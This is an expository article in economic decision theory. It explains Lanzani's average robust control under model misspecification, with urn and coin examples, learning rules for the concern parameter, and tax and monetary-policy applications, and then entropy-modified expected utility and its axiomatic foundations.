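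*Uniform Misspecification Concern* requires the agent to be equally wary of every model. If one act has the same distribution of prizes under ρ as another has under ρ′, she must value the first act given ρ exactly as she values the second given ρ′. In the urn example, a bet on red under the 30% model and a bet on black under the 70% model both win with probability 0.3. If she would swap the red bet for a sure 0.210 on learning that the 30% model fits best, she must be willing to swap the black bet for a sure 0.210 on learning that the 70% model fits best.

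*Uncertainty Neutrality over Models* says that gains under a model have constant value, however well the agent is already doing under that model. Let x, y, w and z be constant acts, and write xρw for the act that pays x if ρ fits best and w otherwise. For every γ in (0,1),

yρz ~ [γx + (1−γ)y]ρw exactly when [(1−γ)x + γy]ρz ~ xρw.

The two comparisons involve the same gain under ρ and the same loss under the other models. The gain is a fraction γ of the utility difference between x and y. Suppose the agent gives the 30% and 70% models equal weight.

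| Comparison | Option | Utility if 30% fits best | Utility if 70% fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes on the 30% model | A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| High stakes on the 30% model | C | 1 | 0.5 |
| | D | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the axiom, an agent who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between C and D. An agent who disliked variation across models would prefer the more even option in each pair, A over B and D over C, which violates the axiom.

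### From the axioms to the formula

Lanzani's Theorem 3 states that, on a sufficiently rich state space, an agent satisfies these five axioms exactly when average robust control represents her preferences in the structured form just described. The richness conditions are fairly demanding:

- at least three models must matter to her;
- each model must allow at least three outcomes that matter;
- each model must give all of its possible outcomes the same probability;
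- every model must have some event with a common probability k, strictly between 0 and 1.

The urn with two models and two colours does not meet these conditions, although the formula still applies to it. It would meet all four if we added a 50% model and used ten numbered balls, so that an outcome is a number and a colour. Balls 1 to 3 are red under the 30% model, balls 1 to 5 under the 50% model, and balls 1 to 7 under the 70% model, with the rest black in each case. Each model then gives ten outcomes a probability of 1/10 each.

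The proof starts with the agent's preferences given any one model. These satisfy the variational axioms and the sure-thing principle, so by Strzalecki's theorem she is a multiplier agent with some reference probability and some strength λ_ρ. At this stage the reference probability is only the one that fits her choices, and it may differ from the model. The model gives every possible ball the same probability, so a bet on ball 1 and a bet on ball 2 have the same distribution of prizes under it. By Uniform Misspecification Concern she values the two bets equally, so her reference probability must also give every possible ball the same weight.

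The next step replaces each act with a list of its values, one for each model. By the sure-thing principle for structured events, two acts with the same list are equally good, because the agent can exchange one for the other a model at a time without ever becoming better or worse off. Uncertainty Neutrality over Models then implies that the values on the list are combined by a weighted average. Lanzani shows this by applying a theorem of Peter Wakker to the agent's preferences and then to the same preferences reversed, which shows that the value the agent attaches to utility under each model is both concave and convex, and therefore linear. Finally, Uniform Misspecification Concern makes λ_ρ the same for every model.

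The theorem makes one uniqueness claim, that all structured representations of the same preferences share the same belief π. An observer can infer π from how the agent values bets on models. If a bet pays 1 when the 30% model fits best and the agent values it at 0.5, her weight on that model is 0.5, whatever her λ.

The set Q of models need not be unique, as Fudenberg and Mudekereza observe. For example, adding a model with zero weight to Q changes none of her choices. The theorem also does not establish that λ is unique and, as with multiplier preferences, λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of u.

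### Without the last two axioms

If we drop Uniform Misspecification Concern but keep the conclusion that each reference probability matches its model, the agent's strength of concern λ_q can differ across models. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* similarly shows that a statistician's strength of concern is the same for every parameter value if and only if she satisfies this axiom. In the urn example, suppose λ is 1 for the 30% model and 2 for the 70% model. The red bet is then worth 0.338 and the black bet 0.367. The agent prefers to bet on black, even though her models and weights treat the colours symmetrically, because she has less trust in the model that favours red.

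Lanzani gives two reasons for using the same λ for every model. First, people doubt the assumption shared by a family of models, rather than particular models within it. For example, a taxpayer who simplifies the tax code to a flat rate may worry that the schedule isn't linear, but is unlikely to have a separate worry about each possible rate. Second, letting λ vary across models would count evidence twice. If q explains the data better than q′, Bayes' rule already raises q's weight relative to q′, and a lower λ_q would favour q again on the same evidence.

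The argument about assumptions is convincing when Q contains different parameter values of one theory. It is weaker for the central bank in Lanzani's example, whose two models rest on different assumptions about inflation and unemployment. The bank could reasonably trust one theory more than the other as an approximation, even if it thought each equally likely to fit best. The double-counting argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to differences in λ that come from the data.

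Dropping Uncertainty Neutrality over Models instead allows a nonlinear function φ of each model's value, so the agent maximises

Σ_q π(q) φ(V_q(f)).

This is the Bayesian criterion that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed, but the remaining axioms narrow it. The Variational Axiom still implies the shift property: adding the same utility in every state cannot change a ranking. For bets on models, φ must therefore be linear or exponential, by the argument that produced the exponential in multiplier preferences, and uncertainty aversion requires the exponential to be concave. The agent then has a second strength, κ, for her doubts about the weights. So within this axiom system, giving up neutrality leads to Hansen and Sargent's rule with two strengths, and theorists who want a more general φ must weaken the Variational Axiom too.

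### What kind of ambiguity aversion is this?

Suppose the agent can bet on which model fits best, with a prize of 1. The bet pays the same whatever the colour of the ball, so she has nothing to distrust within either model. She values this bet at 0.5, the same as a fair coin toss, but values a bet on red at only 0.397, even though it has the same average chance of winning.

An agent who uses average robust control is not averse to ambiguity, if ambiguity means not knowing what weights to put on rival models. Lanzani describes her as concerned about misspecification but ambiguity neutral. In the terms of *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, the minimisation around each model captures fear of misspecification, while the function that combines the results captures attitude to ambiguity. The agent is ambiguity neutral because that function is a plain average.

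Other definitions classify her differently. She satisfies the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler called uncertainty aversion, and satisfies it strictly for the red and black bets. By the usual comparison of ambiguity aversion, which relies on constant acts, she is also more averse than an expected-utility maximiser with the same u and the average model. Lanzani proves this as a corollary but uses the same comparison to define being more *concerned with misspecification*. An observer who sees only choices between uncertain acts and sure outcomes therefore cannot tell whether ambiguity aversion or concern about misspecification explains them, but bets on the models themselves can distinguish the two.

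### The known urn as a lottery or as a model

What average robust control implies for Ellsberg's two urns depends on how the agent regards the known one.

If the draw from the known urn counts as an objective lottery, like the roulette wheel in an Anscombe–Aumann act, a bet on it is a constant act worth 0.5. She then prefers the known urn to the unknown one whichever colour she bets on, and would give up to 0.103 in utility to switch to it. Most of Ellsberg's respondents also preferred the known urn.

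She might instead doubt the model of the known urn too, since the draw could be unfair or the count mistaken. If the probability of red is 0.5 and λ = 1, the bet on the known urn is worth −ln 0.684 ≈ 0.380, as it was for the multiplier agent. This is less than 0.397, so she prefers the *unknown* urn whichever colour she bets on.

The reversal occurs because minus the logarithm is convex. The expectations under the 30% and 70% models are 0.810 and 0.558, and their average is 0.684. For the known urn, she takes minus the logarithm of this average. For the unknown urn, she takes minus the logarithm of each expectation and then averages the results, which gives a larger number whenever the two expectations differ.

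For small λ, the agent deducts roughly λ/2 times the variance under each model from that model's expected utility. The bet's total variance is 0.25 on either urn. On the known urn, all of it lies within the single model. On the unknown urn, the variance within each model is 0.21, and the other 0.04 comes from the models' disagreement about the chance of winning. The agent makes no deduction for that disagreement, so she likes the bet more when more of the total variance comes from it.

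| Equally weighted models | Value around each model | Value of the red bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% red only | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 30% and 70% red | 0.210 and 0.584 | 0.397 |
| 10% and 90% red | 0.065 and 0.841 | 0.453 |
| 0% and 100% red | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent does not know whether the urn is all red or all black. She treats the bet as a fair coin toss, although most people would call this urn highly ambiguous. Each model assigns probability one to a single colour, so any distortion of it has infinite relative entropy.

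Neither view of the known urn is obviously mistaken. Counting the balls removes the fear that the composition is something other than 30% or 70% red, which is a good reason to trust the known urn more. But an agent who distrusts the drawing procedure has the same reason to distrust both urns. A natural compromise is to give the known urn a smaller λ. If λ = 1 for the unknown urn, the agent prefers the known urn for both colours when the known urn's λ is below about 0.85.

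Neither average robust control nor the version with a separate λ_q for each model allows this compromise. A model of the whole situation describes both urns, so λ_q applies to both. For each model, the red and black bets on the unknown urn are together worth at least as much as the two bets on the known urn, again by convexity. The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer the known urn for both colours. To have that preference, her concern would have to vary with the source of uncertainty, as it does in Strzalecki's theorem with two sources.

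### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other example has a single urn of ninety balls, thirty of them red. With only one urn, the agent cannot treat the safer bets as draws from an urn it trusts and the riskier ones as draws from an urn it doubts. Suppose there are two structured models with equal weights, one in which the other sixty balls are all yellow and one in which they are all black, and let λ = 1.

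| Bet | Pays on | Chance of winning, all yellow | Chance of winning, all black | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.237 |
| II | Black | 0 | ⅔ | 0.274 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1 | ⅓ | 0.618 |
| IV | Black or yellow | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.547 |

She prefers II to I and III to IV. The axioms permit this violation of the sure-thing principle, but most of Ellsberg's respondents violated it in the opposite direction, choosing I and IV.

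No belief or λ can make the agent prefer both I to II and IV to III, as long as every model gives red its known probability of ⅓. Let b be a model's probability of black, and let M(w) be the multiplier value of a bet that wins with probability w. M is increasing and convex. To prefer I to II, the agent needs the average of M(b) across models to be below M(⅓). By convexity, that average is at least M of the average b, so the average b must be below ⅓. To prefer IV to III, she needs the average of M(1 − b) to be below M(⅔), so by the same reasoning the average b must be above ⅓. This is the same contradiction that arose for an agent with a single probability.

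The agent also fails to make the majority's choices if she trusts the draw completely and keeps the two compositions as rival models. Bets I and II are then both worth ⅓, and III and IV are both worth ⅔, because she is neutral towards uncertainty about models. The multiplier agent described earlier did make the majority's choices, because she treated the composition as an outcome within a single model that she doubted. An agent who follows average robust control can do the same, but she then has only one model, so averaging plays no role.

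## When does a learning agent end up with expected utility, robust control or maxmin?

An agent who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision sees how well her models predict the results, and has less reason to distrust them if they predict well. Lanzani lets λ respond to this evidence, so the agent's long-run behaviour depends on whether her models are right and how harshly she judges their failures.

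### Updating the weights and the worry

In each period the agent picks an action and sees an outcome. The true distribution of outcomes may differ between actions, but it never changes over time. She ranks the actions by average robust control, using her current π and λ, and considers only the current period's payoff. The outcome then changes both π and λ.

She updates π by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome and rescaling. To set λ, she compares her best structured model with the best alternative from a much wider set of distributions:

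LLR = ln(highest probability of the data under any distribution in the wide set / highest probability of the data under any structured model).

This log-likelihood ratio is zero if a structured model fits as well as any other distribution could. With finitely many outcomes, the wide set can contain every distribution. With continuous outcomes she has to restrict it, because a distribution concentrated on exactly the observed values would make the ratio infinite.

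Suppose she has two models of a coin, 40% heads and 90% heads, with equal weights, and ten tosses give six heads. The probability of that sequence is 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.00053 under the 40% model and 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00005 under the 90% model. Bayes' rule raises the weight on the 40% model to about 0.91. The best unrestricted model is 60% heads, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.00119, so LLR = ln(0.00119/0.00053) ≈ 0.811. She is fairly sure the 40% model is the better of the two, but she has some evidence that neither is right.

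If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of tosses t, so the average ratio, LLR/t, stays at 0.081, the relative entropy of the true coin from the 40% model. Lanzani distinguishes three types of agent by how λ compares with this average in the long run.

- A *statistically sophisticated* agent sets λ = LLR/(ct) for some constant c > 0.
- A *lenient* agent's λ becomes negligible relative to LLR/t. She blames too much of the misfit on chance.
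- A *demanding* agent's λ becomes infinitely large relative to LLR/t. One example is λ = LLR/√t. Lanzani links this type to the "Law of Small Numbers", the mistaken belief that even short runs of data should closely match the true probabilities.

The table gives λ for one rule of each type when exactly 60% of tosses are heads and c = 1.

| Tosses | LLR | Lenient: LLR/t^1.5 | Sophisticated: LLR/t | Demanding: LLR/√t |
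|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.256 |
| 100 | 8.11 | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.811 |
| 10,000 | 811 | 0.0008 | 0.081 | 8.11 |

### Where behaviour settles

Suppose the agent eventually sticks to one action, and one of her models correctly predicts its results. Lanzani proves that if her λ goes to zero whenever the average ratio does, the action is a *self-confirming equilibrium*. This means that it maximises expected utility under some belief over models that predict its results exactly. Those models may still be wrong about actions she doesn't take.

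If none of her models correctly predicts the results of the action she settles on, the three types differ.

| Type | Long-run λ | The action must be a | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Zero | Berk–Nash equilibrium | It maximises expected utility under some belief over the models that best fit its own results |
| Sophisticated | Misfit divided by c | c-robust equilibrium | It is best under average robust control for such a belief and this λ |
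| Demanding | Infinite | Maxmin equilibrium | It has the best worst case over all distributions that the models do not rule out |

"Misfit" is the relative entropy of the action's true results from the best-fitting model. The sophisticated agent's action therefore determines the data, which determine λ, and the action must be the best one given that λ.

In one of Lanzani's examples, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. She sees every toss, whether she bets or not. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and her models are again 40% and 90% heads. The 40% model fits better, with a misfit of 0.081 against 0.311 for the 90% model. A lenient agent comes to trust the 40% model and bets on tails forever, losing 0.2 per toss on average. A demanding agent ends up staying out, since either bet could lose.

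The sophisticated agent's choice depends on c. Under the 40% model, she values a bet on tails at

−(1/λ) ln(0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ),

which is positive only if λ is below ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Her long-run λ is 0.081/c, so she stays out if c is below 0.2 and bets on tails if it is above.

The maxmin rule that the demanding agent reaches is much more extreme than maxmin over her structured models. She guards against every outcome that is possible under her models, however unlikely, so on the urn with models of 30% and 70% red she would value a bet on red at 0 instead of 0.3. None of these limit results leads an agent to an intermediate set of priors such as [0.3, 0.7].

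Chance can also affect how cautious a sophisticated agent becomes. Early results may lead her to settle on an action whose outcomes her models explain well, which leaves λ low, or on one whose outcomes they explain badly, which keeps it high. Two agents with the same models and the same understanding of probability can therefore end up with different attitudes to uncertainty.

Giving each model its own λ, based on its own fit, would not change these long-run results. The models that keep positive weight in the limit all fit equally well, so their λs become equal.

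### Safe payoffs without missed opportunities

Lanzani also asks which type of agent does well. One requirement is *safety*, which means that an agent's long-run average payoff should be at most slightly below what she could guarantee whatever the outcomes. The lenient agent fails this requirement in the coin example because she loses 0.2 per toss, when she could lose nothing by staying out.

Another requirement is *no regret under correct specification*, which means that if one of her models is right or very nearly right, her average payoff should come close to the best available. Suppose the coin lands heads 92% of the time, so the 90% model is only slightly wrong and betting on heads earns 0.84 per toss. A demanding agent still eventually stays out, because even a tiny misfit makes her λ grow without bound. With λ = LLR/√t, however, she stops betting only after roughly 860,000 tosses.

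No fixed λ meets both requirements in this example. If λ is above 0.405, the agent refuses to bet on tails even when the coin is 40% heads and the bet earns 0.2 per toss. If λ is below 0.405, she bets on tails when the coin is 60% heads. To get both cases right, she has to adjust λ according to how badly her models fit the data.

No regret is too strong a requirement when an agent learns about an action only by trying it. Suppose an action costs 0.1 and then gains or loses 1. Under one model it gains with probability 0.9, and under the other it loses with probability 0.9. With equal weights, its expected payoff is −0.1, so an agent who cares only about the current period never tries it, even if the first model is true and the expected payoff is 0.7. An expected-utility maximiser with the same models never tries it either. In the published version of the theorem, Lanzani therefore requires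 only that an agent whose models are nearly right lose little more than an expected-utility maximiser could lose by never trying such actions. This requirement is equivalent to no regret when the same model fits best whatever the agent does.

The theorem shows that for every decision problem and every tolerance, some c makes the sophisticated rule meet both requirements, and that in some decision problems no lenient or demanding rule meets both. This result determines the rate at which λ should respond to the evidence, but not the exact formula. For example, a rule based on the Bayes factor, another statistical measure of fit, has the same long-run behaviour.

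Choosing c involves a trade-off that the theorem does not remove. With c = 0.1, the agent avoids betting on tails when the coin is 60% heads, but she still makes that bet when it is 54% heads and loses 0.08 per toss. With c = 0.05, she avoids every losing bet on tails, but she also declines to bet when the coin is 30% heads, although betting on tails would earn her 0.4 per toss. The theorem allows this because its guarantee applies only when her models are very nearly right. A suitable c also depends on the decision problem, so no single value works for every problem.

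In 2007, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different model of learning, in which a maxmin agent discards combinations of priors and likelihoods that explain the data much worse than the best combination. Lanzani reports that no version of this model meets both requirements. Its agent becomes more confident about which parameters are right but never suspects that every parameter on the list is wrong.

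### Axioms for preferences that change

Lanzani states axioms for this behaviour by giving the agent a separate preference relation ≽^h for each history h of outcomes. Each relation must satisfy the static axioms for average robust control. *Constant Preference Invariance* also requires her ranking of constant acts to be the same after every history, so her utility function u is fixed and only π and λ change with the data.

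*Dynamic Consistency over Models* gives Bayes' rule. It concerns acts whose payoff depends only on which model fits best, and it translates a choice between two such acts after a history into a choice before it. The translation scales down the chance of a good prize under each model by the probability which that model gave to the history. Suppose the coin has landed heads once. The agent must prefer a bet on the 90% model to a bet on the 40% model exactly when, before the toss, she would have preferred

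- a 0.9 chance of the prize if the 90% model fits best, to
- a 0.4 chance of the prize if the 40% model fits best.

With equal initial weights, she prefers the bet on the 90% model, and her new weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

*Asymptotic Frequentism* concerns λ. The agent must value each two-prize bet nearly the same after any two long enough histories with nearly the same outcome frequencies. For example, a bet should be worth about as much to her after 10,000 tosses with 60% heads as after 20,000 with the same share. The average ratio LLR/t settles down along such histories. If λ kept moving between two levels while the frequencies stayed the same, the value of some bet would keep moving too, which would violate the axiom.

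Lanzani presents this axiom as the mark of the sophisticated type, but the axiom alone does not single out that type. A demanding agent's preferences can also settle at the worst case, and a lenient agent's can settle at expected utility. The formal result therefore adds two conditions on the value of some bet on an outcome under a particular model. This value must stay above that of the losing prize, which excludes the demanding agent, and below the bet's expected-utility value, which excludes the lenient one. λ is then proportional to LLR/t in the limit, although the result does not establish that the constant of proportionality is the same for every outcome frequency.

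Other axioms characterise the extreme types. Under *Asymptotic Concern*, if the long-run frequencies match none of the agent's models, she eventually prefers any sure outcome to an act that might turn out worse under a model she takes seriously. Under *Asymptotic Leniency*, her preferences approach those of a Bayesian who maximises expected utility.

### Taxpayers who use one rate

Lanzani applies the theory to people who treat a progressive income tax as a flat one. Under a progressive tax, the marginal rate, which applies to an extra dollar of income, is higher than the average rate. Someone who mistakes the average rate for the marginal one thinks extra work pays better than it does, and so works too much. If she maximises expected utility, this error leads to the odd prediction that a more steeply progressive tax can make people work more.

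In a numerical example, a taxpayer can earn 1 at no effort cost or 2 at an effort cost of 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, so her true expected payoffs are 0.75 and 0.6. She wrongly assumes that the rate she sees applies to both incomes. If she earns 2, she sees a rate of 50% and expects only 0.5 from earning 1, so she keeps earning 2. If she earns 1, she sees a rate of 25%, expects 1.1 from earning 2, and switches. Earning 2 is therefore the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, even though earning 1 has the higher true expected payoff.

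The rate also varies randomly, with variance 1, while she believes the variance is 2. This gives a misfit of about 0.097, and with c = 0.1 her λ is about 0.97. Random changes in the rate matter more at higher incomes, so robust control lowers the value of earning 2 much more than the value of earning 1. If she currently earns 2, she values that at about −3.26 and earning 1 at about −0.47, so she cuts back. (Lanzani's text gives c = 10, but λ would then be only about 0.01 and she would keep earning 2.)

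Lanzani proves that in models of this kind, a c-robust equilibrium never involves more excess work than the Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the taxpayer in this example is worried because she is wrong about the variance, not because the tax is progressive. At any one income, a flat rate fits her average bill perfectly, so the misfit comes entirely from the variance. If she had the variance right, λ would be zero and she would go on overworking.

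Lanzani's evidence comes from a 2020 study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which around 40% of people had beliefs that matched the flat-rate heuristic, but 20% fewer acted on it. An agent who only partly trusts her model would show such a gap between belief and action. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky prefer to attribute their data to differences between people, but say that everyone might instead hold the mistaken belief and respond too weakly. Lanzani notes that weak responses also fit a c-robust equilibrium but not a Berk–Nash one. However, the data do not show that people distrusted the heuristic because it fit their past tax bills poorly.

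Doubt can also make a mistake worse. Suppose a buyer overlooks that sellers with better goods ask higher prices. She bids too low because she doesn't realise that a higher bid would get her better goods on average. Her model also fits her data poorly because it leaves out the link between price and quality, and this poor fit raises λ. Since a bid of zero carries no risk, her doubts make her even less willing to take part in the market.

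### Policy cycles

A sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. Lanzani shows this with a central bank that dislikes both inflation and unemployment and chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one. The aggressive policy raises inflation to reduce unemployment. It also makes inflation more variable, an effect that none of the bank's models includes.

Under the conservative policy, the bank's models explain the data well, so λ falls. The bank then acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser and switches to the aggressive policy because, under its models, lower unemployment is worth the extra inflation. Inflation then swings in ways the models don't explain, so λ rises. The aggressive policy has the worse worst case, so the bank eventually goes back to the conservative one. If c is small enough, neither policy is a c-robust equilibrium, and the bank never stops switching.

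The share of time the bank spends on each policy can still converge. Lanzani proves that any such limit is a *mixed c-robust equilibrium*, in which λ depends on the average misfit across the actions the agent uses, and each of those actions is a best choice at that λ. For example, suppose the misfit is 0 under the conservative policy and 0.05 under the aggressive one, c is 0.1, and the bank is indifferent between the policies at λ = 0.2. The bank must then use the aggressive policy 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.2. A mixed equilibrium always exists. If inflation does more to reduce unemployment, the bank spends more time on the aggressive policy in both the most and the least aggressive equilibria.

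Lanzani compares this pattern with the cycles in monetary policy that Thomas Sargent documented. The bank may not notice the cycle and stop it, because the timing of the switches is random and the bank has less to gain from stopping them as λ approaches the level at which it is indifferent. Adding a preference for simplicity to the criterion can stabilise behaviour.

### Patience and missing tests

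All of these results assume a myopic agent, who ignores what she might learn from today's choice. If she plans ahead, she can foresee that new data will change her λ, and so she may disagree with her future self.

This example is adapted from Lanzani's working paper. An agent can bet on the colour of a ball, with a prize of 1, or take a sure 0.55 and watch the draw. She has two equally weighted models, which put the probability of black at 70% and 30%, and initially λ = 0. She plans to watch one draw and then bet on the colour she saw, because that bet would win with probability 0.58. If the ball is black, the best unrestricted model would have given this result probability 1, and her best structured model gave it 0.7, so LLR = ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.357. If c is about 0.18, λ rises to 2. The bet is now worth only 0.37 to her, so she abandons her plan and takes the sure 0.55 again.

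Theorists could avoid such reversals by requiring from the start that the agent's preferences be consistent over time, or they could model her as playing a game against her future selves. Lanzani leaves a full treatment of patient agents to later work.

The most relevant experiment that Lanzani found is a 2022 study of learning by Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel. One group of participants had a wrong model because they neglected base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with). Even after 200 rounds, their average choices lay between the best response to that model and the best response to equally likely outcomes, and did not match the best response to the frequencies they had seen. A group that started without a fixed model came significantly closer to the best choices. Lanzani reads this as a sign that people with a wrong model keep it but rely on it less. But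 slow learning or careless choices could produce a similar pattern, and the study did not measure attitudes to uncertainty. Lanzani knows of no experiment that directly tests whether having a wrong model, or believing in the Law of Small Numbers, makes people more averse to uncertainty.

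## What is entropy-modified expected utility, and does it express ambiguity aversion?

Entropy-modified expected utility describes an agent who knows the odds exactly but still cares how many ways a lottery can turn out. Suppose a lottery pays 20 dollars with probability 0.6 and 30 dollars otherwise. Splitting the 20-dollar prize into two prizes of 19.50 and 20.50 dollars, each with probability 0.3, keeps the expected payoff the same and barely changes the prizes, so an expected-utility maximiser values the two lotteries almost equally. In experiments, people value the split lottery noticeably less, which economists call the event-splitting effect.

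Mononen (2025), in *On Preference for Simplicity and Probability Weighting*, relaxed the independence axiom to allow for this effect. The theorem shows that, under continuity assumptions, only two kinds of agent are possible. One maximises expected utility with an entropy penalty for complexity, and the other raises each probability to a power.

### Independence for lotteries that share no prizes

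Full independence rules out event splitting. If an agent finds prizes x and y equally good, she must also be indifferent between a half-and-half mixture of x with x and one of y with x. Mixing x with itself just gives x, so she must find x as good as a coin toss between x and y.

That argument mixes x with itself. Rommeswinkel (2025), in *Procedural Mixture Sets*, blocks it with a weaker axiom.

Under *disjoint independence*, if lottery R shares no prizes with P or Q, then for every α in (0,1), P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1−α)R ≽ αQ + (1−α)R.

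Mononen's axiom works similarly. It still lets the agent remove branches that two lotteries have in common, according to *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026).

The usual continuity condition is too strong here. As the gap between the two split prizes closes, the split lottery converges to the original one, so full continuity would make its value converge too, and the effect would vanish. Dong and Mononen therefore replace it with two weaker requirements. Value must change continuously with the probabilities, and also with the prizes as long as distinct prizes stay distinct, but it may jump when two prizes merge.

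The two surviving formulas are

V(P) = Σₓ P(x)u(x) + μH(P)

and

V(P) = Σₓ P(x)^r u(x), with r > 0 and r ≠ 1.

A proof in Rommeswinkel's *Procedural Mixture Spaces* (2019) shows why a closely related set of axioms leads to the same forms. Independence makes the value of a mixture a sum of two terms, one for each part. An agent who doesn't care in which order the stages of a lottery resolve must then weight each part's value by α^r, where α is the part's probability. What remains is a term h(α) for the mixing itself. With three branches of probability x, y and 1−x−y, the total must be the same whether x or y resolves first:

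h(x) + (1−x)^r h(y/(1−x)) = h(y) + (1−y)^r h(x/(1−y)).

If r = 1, only multiples of Shannon entropy solve this equation. For example, for branches with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the total entropy is 1.040 whether the ½ branch is resolved first (0.693 + ½ × 0.693) or a ¼ branch is resolved first (0.562 + ¾ × 0.637).

If r ≠ 1, the solutions are multiples of 1 − x^r − (1−x)^r. The sum of this term over a lottery is a constant minus a multiple of Σ P(x)^r, so a shift in u absorbs it and the power form has no separate entropy term. The zero point of u therefore affects the agent's choices, which it doesn't under expected utility.

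### Valuing a lottery before and after a split

Suppose a lottery yields utility 1 with probability 0.5, utility 0.5 with probability 0.3 and utility 0 with probability 0.2. In the table, one prize at a time is split into two almost identical prizes, each with half the original prize's probability.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Entropy form, μ = −0.1 | Power form, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.650 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
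| Best prize split | 0.650 | 0.512 | 0.497 |
| Middle prize split | 0.650 | 0.526 | 0.538 |
| Worst prize split | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.553 |

In the entropy form, splitting a branch of probability p into two equal halves lowers the value by 0.1 × p ln 2, whatever the prize. In the power form, the same split multiplies the branch's contribution by 2^(1−r), here 0.87, so it lowers the value if the prize has positive utility, raises it if the utility is negative, and changes nothing if the utility is 0. An observer can therefore distinguish the two agents by splitting good and bad prizes that have the same probability.

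The power form is a special case of the original version of prospect theory, which values a lottery at Σ w(P(x))u(x) for some weighting function w and which Mononen axiomatised separately. So either complexity or the way people perceive probabilities can explain the same event-splitting data.

### Why entropy and not another penalty

Many penalties produce event splitting. Dong and Mononen show that a weaker axiom allows any penalty that is a sum of terms, one for each branch, such as the quadratic cost γ(1 − Σ P(x)²). Under this axiom, the agent may replace the common part of two lotteries with another but may not remove it. They cite Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), who asked people which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy and found that 82% chose this weaker axiom.

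Suppose an agent with a quadratic cost and γ = 0.2 can have a sure utility of 0.5 or a coin toss between 0.4 and 0.7. The toss has an expected utility of 0.55 and a cost of 0.1, so it is worth 0.45 and she takes the sure 0.5. Suppose instead that she gets her chosen option with a 10% chance, and the same new prize otherwise. The toss's advantage in expected utility shrinks to 0.005, but its extra cost shrinks to 0.001, so she switches to the toss. With an entropy cost, the extra cost shrinks in proportion to the advantage in expected utility, so this reversal never happens.

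Dong and Mononen accordingly note that Mononen's model rules out the common-ratio effect, in which scaling down the chances in both options reverses a choice. That holds when the prize that fills the remaining probability is not already in either option. In the classic version of the effect, that prize is zero, which the riskier option already includes, and the entropy form allows the reversal. For example, let 3,000 dollars have utility 0.75, 4,000 dollars have utility 1, and μ be −0.2. A sure 3,000 is worth 0.75, more than an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. When both chances are cut to a quarter, a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.075, less than a 20% chance of 4,000, which is worth 0.100.

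### The sign of the entropy term

Mononen calls the term an entropic cost in the abstract, as does the Center for Mathematical Economics in *New Publication by Lasse Mononen in Journal of Economic Theory* (2026). Dong and Mononen subtract a cost of γH(P), with γ > 0, so complexity aversion means μ < 0 in the notation used here.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza describe E_q[u] + μH(q) as the subjective version of Mononen's criterion, but they treat a positive μ as aversion to complexity. In their criterion, the entropy is that of the worst-case beliefs of an agent who fears misspecification, so the sign of μ has a different meaning there. Without that fear, a positive μ raises the value of actions with spread-out outcomes.

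Cancellation axioms alone do not determine the sign of the entropy coefficient, and Rommeswinkel's theorem allows it to be any real number. Dong and Mononen use a further axiom that can determine the sign, requiring that if P is at least as good as Q, then P is at least as good as any mixture of the two. When utility is unbounded in both directions, this axiom holds exactly when the cost is concave, which makes the cost nonnegative and means that splitting a branch never lowers it.

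Mononen also offers the model with a positive μ as a foundation for logit choice, a standard model of random choice. An agent who can choose her own probabilities and maximises expected utility plus μH picks each option with probability proportional to exp(u/μ) if μ is positive, and never randomises if μ is negative. For example, if two options have utilities of 1 and 0 and μ = 0.5, she picks the better one 88% of the time.

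### Earlier derivations

An entropy term had appeared in decision theory before, as a utility of gambling. *Utility of Gambling I* (Luce, Ng and colleagues, 2008) starts from preferences over gambles and over their joint receipt (getting two things at once). Its axioms lead to a utility term plus a term that depends on the events and on the agent's subjective weights for them. The second term measures the value of going through the gamble. If every branch leaves the agent exactly as she was, the utility term is zero and only the second term remains.

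Rommeswinkel derived the entropy term by dropping the standard assumption that a lottery between a and a is simply a, because a wheel still has to spin before the agent gets a. He kept the usual axioms of weak order, continuity and independence. In the 2025 paper, he applies the result to the time people take to decide. In a made-up example, a choice with a 50–50 split takes 1.5 seconds, one with a 25–75 split takes 1.3 seconds, and a trivial one takes 0.5 seconds.

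The 2019 paper also explains the choices that Allais described. The prizes are in millions, and the table assumes utilities of 1 for 500, 0.85 for 100 and 0 for nothing, with μ = −0.05.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Entropy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 for certain | 0.850 | 0 | 0.850 |
| B: 500 with 10%, 100 with 89%, nothing with 1% | 0.857 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
| C: 100 with 11%, nothing with 89% | 0.094 | 0.347 | 0.076 |
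| D: 500 with 10%, nothing with 90% | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.084 |

Expected utility favours B and D. The entropy penalty reverses the choice between A and B, because only B is uncertain, but hardly affects the choice between C and D. The agent then picks A and D, as Allais's subjects typically did.

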